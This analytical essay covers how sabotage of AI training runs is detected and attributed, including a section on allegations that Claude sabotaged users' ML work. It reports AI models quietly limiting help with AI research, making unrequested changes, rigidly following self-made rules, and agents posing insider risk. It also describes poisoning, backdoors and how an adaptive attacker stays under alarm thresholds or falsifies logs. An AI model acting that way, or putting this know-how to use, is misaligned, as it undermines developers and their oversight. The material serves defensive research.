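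In an earlier essay, Banerjee applies the argument to someone who tampers with a model's weights directly. Weights set to zero are easy to spot, and adding random noise makes the loss rise sharply. Developers routinely save checkpoints and record each one's validation loss (its loss on held-out text), so a sudden rise stands out from earlier values.

Tampering with the training data also looks like a weak way to sabotage a run. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) found that attackers who could change only the training data of image classifiers did little damage to overall accuracy and often failed on deep networks. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) notes that a model with lower general accuracy would usually fail a validation test. Outsiders who plant text on the web also can't control whether it survives filtering or ends up in the training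 set.

Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage unlikely at the level of AI capability they describe, because governments have so far had little incentive to spend heavily on it. They expect that incentive to grow as AI becomes central to weapons development.

Banerjee also concedes that some damage hurts real-world performance without lowering benchmark scores, and that when a score does fall, the source may be hard to find. Developers may also be moving too fast to look at the evidence they have.

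### Gradual damage leaves no clean checkpoint nearby

The argument about logged checkpoints works well for abrupt damage. The last checkpoint before the tampering is an undamaged copy of nearly the same model, so the team can compare the damaged model with it directly. A cumulative-sum test would quickly reveal even a small jump in the loss. Tampering with a saved checkpoint is even easier to catch. If the program stores a fingerprint of the file when saving it, any later change to the file will produce a mismatch, whatever its effect on the loss.

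When degradation is slow, neighbouring checkpoints contain almost the same damage, and ordinary training also makes each one different from the last. The team then has to rely on an uncertain forecast of the healthy loss. Banerjee and Aarne describe a related difficulty. They recommend checking a deployed model's weights against the fingerprint of the approved version, but point out that this doesn't work during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no stable fingerprint.

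Monitoring is a good defence against abrupt damage and against damage severe enough to make a new model worse than an older one, but a poor defence against gradual damage that wastes about a tenth of the compute, or nine days of a 90-day run. Benchmarks are too noisy to detect a loss that small.

### What the attacker can reach

The checks that a team can trust depend on what the attacker is able to change.

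| Attacker can change | What should react | What the team can't rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | Held-out loss for each kind of text; benchmarks on the affected subject; file fingerprints, if the change came after approval | Training loss, because it is measured on the altered text; replay and training invariants, because the calculations are correct; reference runs that used the same data |
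| Code and settings | Comparison with the approved recipe; training invariants; comparison with independent code; reference runs from an older, reviewed copy | Replay of the same code; any loss, test score or check that the altered code produces |
| Hardware | Replay on other machines; comparison of results that should be identical | The suspect machine's own readings; the manufacturer's diagnostic tests; loss and gradient norm, which often don't change |
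| Monitoring records | New tests of stored checkpoints on separate machines; comparison with a second copy of the logs | Dashboards, alarms and thresholds; stored scores and reference curves |

These kinds of access overlap. The training program usually calculates its own loss and sends the result to the dashboard, so someone who can change the program can also falsify the loss curve without touching the stored logs. A team that worries about its code should therefore check the curve by recalculating some of the values with separate software.

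Comparing a dataset with its approved fingerprint reveals only changes made after approval. If an insider edits a file after that point, the data no longer matches. An outsider's bad text arrives before the team approves the dataset, so the fingerprint already covers it. Replaying computation on other machines can reveal a hardware fault only if those machines are sound. If someone has tampered with low-level software that the whole cluster shares, every machine may repeat the same error.

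### Damage through the order of the data

Sabotage can harm training even when every example is genuine. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) changed only the order of the training examples given to small classifiers. When they reordered whole batches, one image classifier's accuracy rose from 96% to over 99% on its training images but fell from 91% to between 78% and 80% on new images. Engineers who looked only at training accuracy would have thought the run was going unusually well.

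The effect depended on the task. Reordering whole batches barely changed the accuracy of a model that sorted news articles. Moving individual examples between batches did much more harm and reduced the image classifiers to little better than guessing. In another test, bad ordering during a single epoch (one full pass through the data) set an image classifier back for more than 90 epochs. But these models went through their data 50 to 200 times, while language models see most of their pre-training text only once or a few times. It is unclear how far the results apply to language models.

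*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports an even larger effect on a small arithmetic problem. A model trained on examples in random order reached only 0.30% accuracy after 5,000 epochs. With two fixed orders it reached 99.5%, and with another it did not learn at all. Every version used the same examples, so inspecting their content could not have told the versions apart. This is one researcher's result on a toy problem, and nobody has shown a comparable effect in a large language model.

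The defence is to make the order of the training examples verifiable. Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers should be able to show where the randomness used to select batches came from. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes doing this with a program that derives the order from the dataset and a random number. An auditor can then recalculate the order and compare it with the one the run used. Changing even one bit of the data would produce a completely different order, so an attacker couldn't choose examples to suit their positions in the order.

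Grouping examples into batches before shuffling them is weak evidence of sabotage, because programmers also do this by accident. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) found 290 public code files that did this, compared with about 10,800 that shuffled first.

### Damage through the content of the data

Random noise in training data harms a model surprisingly little. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models of 124 million parameters on text mixed with meaningless tokens. The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% when 5% of the data was noise, and by about 1% when 20% was. The 0.2% increase is no larger than the error in Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model, so a team that compared only the final held-out loss with a forecast could miss it.

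The training loss would be much more revealing. A model can't predict random tokens, so with a vocabulary of about 50,000, its loss on each one is up to 10.8 nats. If the loss on ordinary text is about 3 nats per token, 5% noise would add up to 0.4 nats to the average. The noise would also be obvious to anyone who read a sample of the data. Crude contamination therefore tends to be conspicuous and do little harm, the opposite of what a patient saboteur would want. But loss doesn't fully measure the harm. One model in the same study, trained on a different kind of noise, had a lower loss than a comparable model but was about 1.5% less accurate on later tasks.

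Larger models may tolerate less noise in their training data. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and found that noise could make the loss rise and stay high. This happened more often in larger models, especially those with more layers. With 5% noise of the most disruptive type they tested, a 35-layer model failed in 15% of its runs. Chance also affected the outcome. Of four runs of another model that had 15% noise and differed only in their random seeds, two failed and two remained stable.

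The same study gives defenders a way to tell bad data from a learning rate that is too high. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest attention logit at step 1,000. It exceeded about 4,000 in every run that failed because of the learning rate. Runs with noisy data failed once it passed about 1,800, and it never reached 4,000 in those runs. Their weights were also smaller overall. These thresholds come from short runs, so a team would need to recalibrate them for its own model. Normalising the queries and keys, a common technique for keeping attention logits small, prevented all the failures, but it would also remove this warning sign, and the noise could still make the model slightly worse.

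Far less data is enough to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The models behaved normally without the trigger. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) used a larger share, 0.1% of the data, and found that backdoors could survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Neither result implies that a few hundred documents could lower a model's general ability, which would require affecting most of what the model does rather than teaching it one unusual response.

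Damage confined to one subject lies somewhere in between. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. Screening the model's answers against a database of medical facts caught about 92% of the harmful ones.

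Careful testing can sometimes find a trace that a quick comparison misses. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* concludes that versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data performed about as well on medical exams as versions fine-tuned on clean data. Most of the published scores support this, but on one set of exam questions, the version trained on false vaccine advice scored 69.9% and its clean counterpart 73.6%. The gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

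Outsiders may most easily damage a model's performance in less common languages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) shows that outsiders can get text into web-scale training data in practical quantities, and warns that they could more easily saturate a language with little text online. Measuring held-out loss on trusted text in each language would help reveal such damage.

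*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) divides defences into methods that remove suspicious examples before training, methods that limit their influence during training, and methods that test or repair the finished model with a small clean dataset. All of them address data, so they don't protect against altered code or hardware.

### The attacker's trade-off

An attacker who does less damage at each step can go undetected for longer and do more damage in total. If the healthy baseline is known, a cumulative-sum test would detect an attack that wastes a tenth of the compute after the run had lost the equivalent of about 39 steps, but it would detect one that wastes 1% only after the run had lost about 390.

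This advantage is limited because the run ends. Once damage is slight enough to go undetected until then, making it slighter only reduces the harm. An attacker who wasted 1% of each day in a 90-day run would delay the team by less than a day in total, even if nobody noticed.

*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) analyses this trade-off mathematically. It defines total damage as the size of the shift multiplied by the detection delay, and assumes the attacker knows what rate of false alarms the defender accepts. The most damage the attacker can expect to do then grows in proportion to the square root of the average time between false alarms.

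Making false alarms rarer adds little delay in detecting an accidental fault of fixed size, but making them a hundred times rarer increases the most damage an attacker who adapts to the alarm can do about tenfold. A team worried about sabotage should therefore tolerate more false alarms than one worried only about accidents, and it needs enough staff to investigate them.

Keeping the alarm's internal state secret also helps. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017), a study of industrial control systems, points out that to be sure of staying below a cumulative-sum threshold, an attacker must know the test's exact running score. A test that judges each reading separately keeps no running score, so it lacks this protection.

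The limit on total harm depends on assumptions that may fail in a real run:

- **The team knows the healthy loss.** If its forecast is wrong by 0.2%, an attacker could waste about 12% of the compute for the whole run, or nearly 11 days out of 90.
- **The damage appears in the signal.** The fault in BLOOM's small layers did not affect the training loss, so no test of that curve could have limited the harm.
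- **The harm stops when the interference stops.** In the experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, one epoch of bad ordering had effects that lasted for dozens more.
- **The alarm ends the attack.** If engineers repair the damage as an ordinary bug and leave the attacker's access in place, the attacker can start again.
- **The records are genuine.** An attacker who controls the logged loss can keep the test from ever raising an alarm.

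### Protections that do not depend on curves

A team can check for unauthorised changes directly instead of waiting for their effect on the model. This check works equally well whether a change wastes 1% of the compute or half of it.

The main tool for protecting code and settings is a digital signature, a short string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The program that launches the run can be set to start only if the code, the settings and the list of data files all carry valid signatures. If two people must sign, one insider or one stolen account isn't enough to get a change through. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this kind of joint approval for changes to datasets and data filters, and the same rule can cover training code and learning-rate schedules.

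A signature proves who approved a change, but not that the change is good. Two honest reviewers could easily have approved the line that gave SmolLM3's processors the same random seed. Senior managers are a further risk because they can often override security controls. Banerjee and Aarne also list AI agents with their own goals as possible attackers. Where AI agents write or review the code, approvals from two copies of the same model shouldn't count as independent.

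Each data file needs a record of where it came from and every change made to it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the approved files in write-once storage and recalculating their fingerprints at intervals. They also suggest planting samples that the data filters should reject, since a filter that lets them through may be compromised. A similar drill could test the run's alarms by giving a copy of the monitoring program a loss curve with a known fault.

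Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a tamper-proof record of all training data as a central protection, but says frontier companies probably don't have one yet. The paper is about hidden loyalties in AI models, but the same record would help with slow degradation. If a team later found that a model was weak in one subject, it could look up exactly what data the model was trained on and when.

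Monitoring records need protection from the people and programs being monitored. Banerjee mentions Stuxnet, the sabotage program that damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. One precaution is to send every measurement immediately to a separate system, run by different staff, where the training team can add entries but can't edit or delete them. That system should also store the alarm thresholds, the reference curves and the access logs, which record who opened or changed each file.

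Separate storage keeps anyone from rewriting the history later, but it doesn't help if the training program sends false numbers. To check those numbers, a second group can load stored checkpoints on its own machines and measure their loss with its own code and text. A test on 493 million tokens, as in the Celerity project, would take about as much compute as five training steps of the K2 Team's largest model, because testing skips the compute-intensive calculation of gradients. Testing all 90 or so of that run's long-term checkpoints would add about 0.1% to its compute.

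A complete record of training would include the weights, gradients, settings and data at every step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect that to take far too much storage. They suggest developing deterministic training runs that independent auditors can repeat. The team could then keep only signed checkpoints, the random seeds, and a list of the data and approved changes, and an auditor could recreate any stretch of the run from those. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that many security measures slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them. Fingerprints and separate logs need little attention once they are in place, but two-person approval delays every change.

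## How long before a team suspects an attacker rather than a bug?

Engineers who find a fault in a training run usually assume it was an accident, and they are usually right. Most of them have dealt with hundreds of bugs and failing chips but have never seen a case of sabotage. To suspect sabotage, they need evidence that would be much more likely after an attack than after an accident, and a loss curve rarely provides it.

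### What changes the odds

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds of sabotage after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under sabotage / chance of the evidence under an accident)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that one unexplained anomaly in 1,000 is sabotage (nobody has measured the real share). The odds of sabotage then start at 1 to 999. If sabotage and a bug are equally likely to produce the loss curve that the team sees, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Another week of the same curve also has a ratio of 1. More data can make the team certain that the loss is too high, but its estimate of the chance of sabotage should stay at 0.1%.

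In practice the ratio is probably not exactly 1. Engineers soon fix the bugs that trigger alarms, so the faults that stay unexplained for weeks tend to be ones that don't trigger them, whatever the cause. The absence of an alarm is therefore weaker evidence of an attacker than it might seem.

Evidence about people and accounts can have a much larger likelihood ratio. The next table adds three such pieces of evidence one at a time, each updating the odds from the row above. All the chances are assumptions.

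| Evidence | Chance under sabotage | Chance under an accident | Ratio | Probability of sabotage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss is too high | Equal | Equal | 1 | 0.1% |
| The faulty line has no approved author | 50% | 1% | 50 | 4.8% |
| An account with no reason to open the file did so just before the damage began | 40% | 2% | 20 | 50% |
| Someone undoes the repair, and the fault returns | 30% | 1% | 30 | 97% |

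After the first finding, an accident is still about twenty times as likely as sabotage, because engineers in a hurry sometimes skip a review. Sabotage becomes nearly certain only with all three findings.

The table also multiplies the ratios, which assumes that the findings are independent, and they may not be. An engineer who skips a review to fix an urgent problem at night might leave both an unapproved change and an odd entry in the access log. If the odd entry appears in 20% of accidents that involve an unapproved change, instead of 2%, its ratio falls from 20 to 2. The final probability is then 75%, which justifies a serious investigation but not an accusation.

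A symptom that returns after each fix has a ratio close to 1, because this also happens without an attacker. The largest *K2-Horizon* run failed more than forty times from one checkpoint, and as far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with it. A failing chip also keeps making errors until someone removes it. The 30 in the table applies to a narrower event, in which engineers repair a specific line or setting, confirm the repair, and later find that the old version is back. Even this can happen innocently, for example when a colleague merges an old copy of the file.

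Finding no unapproved change is evidence against sabotage, though it is weaker evidence than finding one would be for it. If half of all attacks would leave an unapproved change and the team's records show none, the probability of sabotage falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000. It falls by less if the attacker could have edited the records.

Checking the logs can be worthwhile even when sabotage is very unlikely. Suppose an attack would waste $10 million of a $100 million run, and a log check would expose half of all attacks early enough to prevent the waste. If the chance of sabotage is 1 in 1,000, the check saves an average of $5,000 per anomaly (0.001 × 0.5 × $10 million), far more than an hour or two of an engineer's time costs. A team that checks the logs whenever it debugs an unexplained fault doesn't need to suspect anyone first. Otherwise, security staff may have the evidence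 but not know about the anomaly, and the engineers investigating it may never ask for the logs.

### The ByteDance case

In the closest public case, ByteDance said a doctoral intern tampered with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024 because the intern was dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance dismissed the intern in August. In November it sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*).

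ByteDance says the tampering disrupted a research project in its commercial technology team but did not affect its official projects or other business. Fortune (2024) describes social media posts claiming that the intern had planted something like a virus in the training system and caused up to $10 million in damage. Other posts claimed that months of work were lost, or that the intern sat in meetings about the trouble while "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance confirmed the misconduct but rejected the rumours of millions of dollars in damage and thousands of affected processors, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*.

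The story about the meetings is unverified, but the risk it describes is real. An insider who attends the troubleshooting meetings learns which explanations the team has ruled out and what it plans to check next. A team that begins to suspect sabotage therefore has a reason to investigate that possibility in a smaller group.

Wang and Jin reported in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that a court in Beijing's Haidian district had accepted the suit. The outcome does not appear to be public, so the account of the tampering is still ByteDance's allegation.

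If the tampering began in June and ByteDance dismissed the intern in August, between one and three months passed. ByteDance must have identified the intern somewhat earlier, but it hasn't published when its engineers first suspected a person, so outsiders can't tell how long they treated the trouble as a bug.

Attribution was probably faster in this case than it would be for slow degradation. The suspect was an insider using accounts and machines whose records the company controlled, and the tampering disrupted training jobs, which gave the engineers failures to investigate.

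One case can't show how often sabotage happens. Insurance Journal (2024) notes that a lawsuit against an intern for so large a sum is unusual in China. Companies have good reasons to settle such cases quietly, so sabotage could account for a larger share of anomalies than the public record suggests.

### Stuxnet and fast16

Industrial sabotage prepared by a state can go unidentified for years. The best-known example is Stuxnet, which produced false normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010, and analysts at Symantec later found that a version had been in circulation by November 2007, more than two and a half years earlier. The plant's engineers could see centrifuges failing during that time, but centrifuges of that type often broke down anyway.

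An older program is closer to the sabotage of a training run because its target was calculation. *fast16*, published by the security firm SentinelOne in April 2026, dates the program's core components to 2005. The program altered the results of high-precision calculation software as it ran. It also spread between computers, and SentinelOne's researchers believe the aim was to make a whole facility produce equivalent wrong answers. An engineer who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on another computer would then have got the same wrong number. Replaying a training run on other machines can likewise miss sabotage if those machines are also compromised.

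The possible targets of fast16 include LS-DYNA, a program that simulates crashes and explosions. The security blog Reversemode (2026) analysed the part of fast16 that interferes with physics calculations and found a very specific, tailored mathematical model. The blog considers an Iranian nuclear programme a plausible target because Iranian scientists had publicly acknowledged using LS-DYNA.

The report came almost 21 years after the code. For over a decade, a copy sat largely undetected on VirusTotal, a public service that scans files for malware, according to daily.dev's *20-Year-Old Malware Rewrites History of Cyber Sabotage*. The security industry may have taken a different amount of time to detect the malware than the victims did. The victims may have noticed wrong results within weeks and blamed their own models, or they may have found the program and kept quiet.

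Training differs from these cases in several ways, some of which favour the defender. The operators of the centrifuges that Stuxnet attacked depended on their instruments, and nobody could measure afterwards how fast a centrifuge had been spinning. In a training run, a second group can test the stored checkpoints months later. Training software also changes constantly, so a hidden modification has to survive those changes. fast16, by contrast, runs only on single-processor computers with Windows XP, an operating system from 2001.

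Other differences favour the attacker. A physics calculation has one right answer, so an independent calculation can prove a result wrong, but a training team has only a forecast of the final loss to compare against. A slightly weaker model also doesn't break down as a centrifuge does. An attacker who wants to spoil one 90-day run has to stay hidden for only 90 days, a small fraction of the time that either program went unidentified.

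According to the summary on daily.dev, researchers see AI training as a modern target for this kind of attack. There is no public evidence that anyone has used such a tool against a training run.

### When users suspected Claude

People can also suspect sabotage too quickly. On 24 November 2026, Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur and former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Anthropic's AI model Claude would try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Other users soon reported similar experiences.

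The most detailed complaint came from a developer of pixel-art models who posts as Astropulse. The Chinese technology site Huxiu describes it in *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026). A model the developer built with Claude's help produced worse images after 24,000 training steps than one built with Google's Gemini Neon did after 4,000. An audit of the code found three faults. Claude had frozen the part of the model that responds to text, against explicit instructions. It had not stored the processed text for reuse, so the program recalculated it at every step. The gradient accumulation routine ran four to six times per training step, which slowed training. The developer also asked Gemini to audit other projects. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) reports that this audit found what the developer called "active decisions" to slow the tools down.

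Anthropic's spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, denied the accusation within days, writing in a post that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work" (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*). Arbus said that Claude sometimes makes mistakes which other agents may find, and that some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. Huxiu adds that Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in its internal work, and in models without the training limits described below.

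The accusers' evidence was weak under Bayes' rule, because an auditor who searches a large body of code for bad decisions will usually find some, whether or not anyone intended harm. All three faults in the pixel-art project could be ordinary mistakes, and two of them mainly wasted time. An audit like this would be strong evidence of sabotage only if the same auditor, without knowing which model had written which code, found far fewer such faults in other models' work.

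Some users also confronted Claude and treated its apology as a confession. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, points out that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even when it has made a good choice. If an innocent model is as likely to apologise as a guilty one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the apology is not evidence of guilt. Breunig had also not seen any complete records of the disputed sessions or any repeatable experiment.

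Breunig's own explanation matters for any team that uses AI agents to write training code, because current models make many decisions without asking. During Breunig's experiments, a passing remark could lead Claude to change several variables in the next run without mentioning it, and models from other developers caused similar problems. When agents behave this way, a change that no person approved is much weaker evidence of sabotage. If such changes turn up in 30% of accidents instead of 1%, the ratio in the table's second row falls from 50 to less than 2. To keep that evidence useful, a team has to hold agents to the same approval rules as engineers, so that unapproved changes are rare again.

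A controlled experiment offers better evidence than an audit. In *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), Xinya Du of the University of Texas at Dallas gave Anthropic's coding agent the same tasks under three different prompts. The first contained only the task, the second also said that the code would become training data for a new model, and the third added that no human would review the output. If Claude sabotaged AI development when it expected no human review, the results should have been worst with the third prompt.

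One task was to write faster low-level routines for graphics processors. At first the prediction seemed to hold. In the third version, Claude took 42% longer, and 25% fewer of its routines beat the standard ones, according to Huxiu. Critics then pointed out that the analysis had overlooked a 1,200-second time limit. In a larger rerun with 36 tasks, the gap in quality shrank to 7%, which could easily be chance. Claude had written about a quarter more code and run more commands when told that nobody would check, which is hard to reconcile with slacking.

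The other task was to repair a planted bug in a small language model's training program. Every run found the same fix, and validation loss was 1.461 in all versions, so the task was too easy to reveal a small difference in effort or skill.

KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) concludes that the first 295 sessions did not demonstrate sabotage, though Claude worked differently when the description changed. Zafar (2026) reports in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* that by 4 December the study had grown to 855 sessions and included a fourth version, in which an engineer reviews every line. Zafar's main point is that Du's method used test programs to measure whether the code worked, and never relied on Claude's own account.

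The experiment doesn't rule out all misbehaviour by Claude. KIberblick reports that the first 295 sessions used Claude Opus 5.5, while some of the dispute concerned the newer Fable 5.2. Comparing descriptions also can expose only misbehaviour that depends on the description. It would miss a model that did slightly worse work on every machine-learning task, because that model would do equally badly in all versions.

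The accusers also had a reason to start with higher odds than 1 to 999. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its documentation said the model would limit its help with some AI research in ways users couldn't see. Researchers protested, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). People who remembered this had good reason to take a second accusation seriously.

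Another explanation is that Fable 5.2 really is weaker at some of this work. When Anthropic released the model, it said that training had limited certain skills, including optimising low-level routines and improving language-model designs, to about the level of Opus 5.5. A user who compared its work with a competitor's could be disappointed under either explanation. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, wrote on 30 November that it was still unclear whether the complaints were connected to the documented safeguards.

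Thousands of users suspected sabotage within about four days, while engineers at ByteDance often spent weeks on problems caused by faulty chips before they suspected the hardware. The evidence against Claude was no better than in the ByteDance cases, but the users needed much less of it because they had a motive in mind and knew of a recent precedent.

### Attribution between states

Suspicion of a foreign government is harder to confirm, and a mistake could be far more dangerous. The origin of fast16 is still uncertain and disputed after two decades, even with a full technical analysis and the code publicly available. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls the program almost certainly state-sponsored and "probably US in origin". Part of the evidence is a reference to fast16 in material that the Shadow Brokers, an anonymous group, leaked from the US National Security Agency.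 The summary on daily.dev describes the attribution as unclear. In *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, the Chinese security firm Antiy rejects SentinelOne's presentation of the discovery, and the title describes the disclosure itself as a hostile act.

This matters because some strategists want states to rely on the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival states could deter one another from racing for dominance in AI by threatening to disable the project of any state that tried. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The responses they describe range from espionage to air strikes on data centres, and one of the early steps is to quietly degrade a rival's training so that the finished model performs worse than expected.

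Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that the nuclear comparison is misleading. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the retaliation would be devastating, whereas AI progress is gradual and hard to see from outside, states have not agreed on what would justify sabotage, and sabotaging a project might only delay it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence doesn't require the certainty of nuclear retaliation, and that states can make the threat clearer by stating in advance which projects they would not tolerate.

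Slow degradation fits this scheme badly because it is hard to attribute, and a threat deters only if the target connects the damage with the threat. If a laboratory blames a poor learning rate for its disappointing model, the sabotage has delayed its work, but its government has learned nothing. The saboteur could announce the sabotage, but it would then lose its access and might provoke retaliation.

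Mistaking a bug for an attack may be the more serious error. A government that expects sabotage starts with much higher odds. If it thinks one anomaly in ten is an attack, a single unapproved change with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises the probability of an attack to 85%, compared with 4.8% for a team that started from one in 1,000. Large runs produce dozens of anomalies even when everyone is honest, so a tense government could easily find one that looks like an attack and have to decide how to respond before anyone could trace the cause.

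Evidence that both sides could check would help more than clearer rules about acceptable targets, which would not settle whether an attack had happened. A laboratory that can replay its run from signed checkpoints could at least establish whether the fault was in its own approved code, without having to persuade anyone to accept its interpretation of a loss curve.

### An estimate for each stage

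The table gives estimates as of December 2026 for a well-staffed company and a 90-day run. "Slow damage" means gradual degradation that wastes about a tenth of the compute. The time in each row is measured from the end of the previous stage, except in the last two rows, where it is measured from when the team first suspects an attacker.

| Stage | Abrupt damage | Slow damage | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
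| Notice that something is wrong | Hours if it shows in the loss, otherwise a week or more | Several weeks, or not before the run ends | Calculations and accidental faults; the slow case is inference |
| Diagnose the fault | Hours to two weeks | Days to several weeks | Production records; the slow case is inference |
| Suspect a person | A day if the team checks its logs routinely, otherwise weeks or never | The same | Inference |
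| Attribute it to an insider | Days to two months | Weeks to months | The ByteDance dates, and inference |
| Attribute it to a state | Years, and perhaps never with certainty | The same | Stuxnet and fast16, by analogy |

For slow damage, most of the uncertainty is in the first row. Even with a near-perfect forecast, the best statistical test would take about a week to detect waste that began halfway through the run. A team with ordinary dashboards would probably finish the run without suspecting anyone.

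The third row is the easiest for a company to change. Diagnosis leads to a line of code, a setting, a data file or a machine, and each has a history of who changed it. If engineers look up that history as soon as they find the fault, they can begin to suspect a person the same day.
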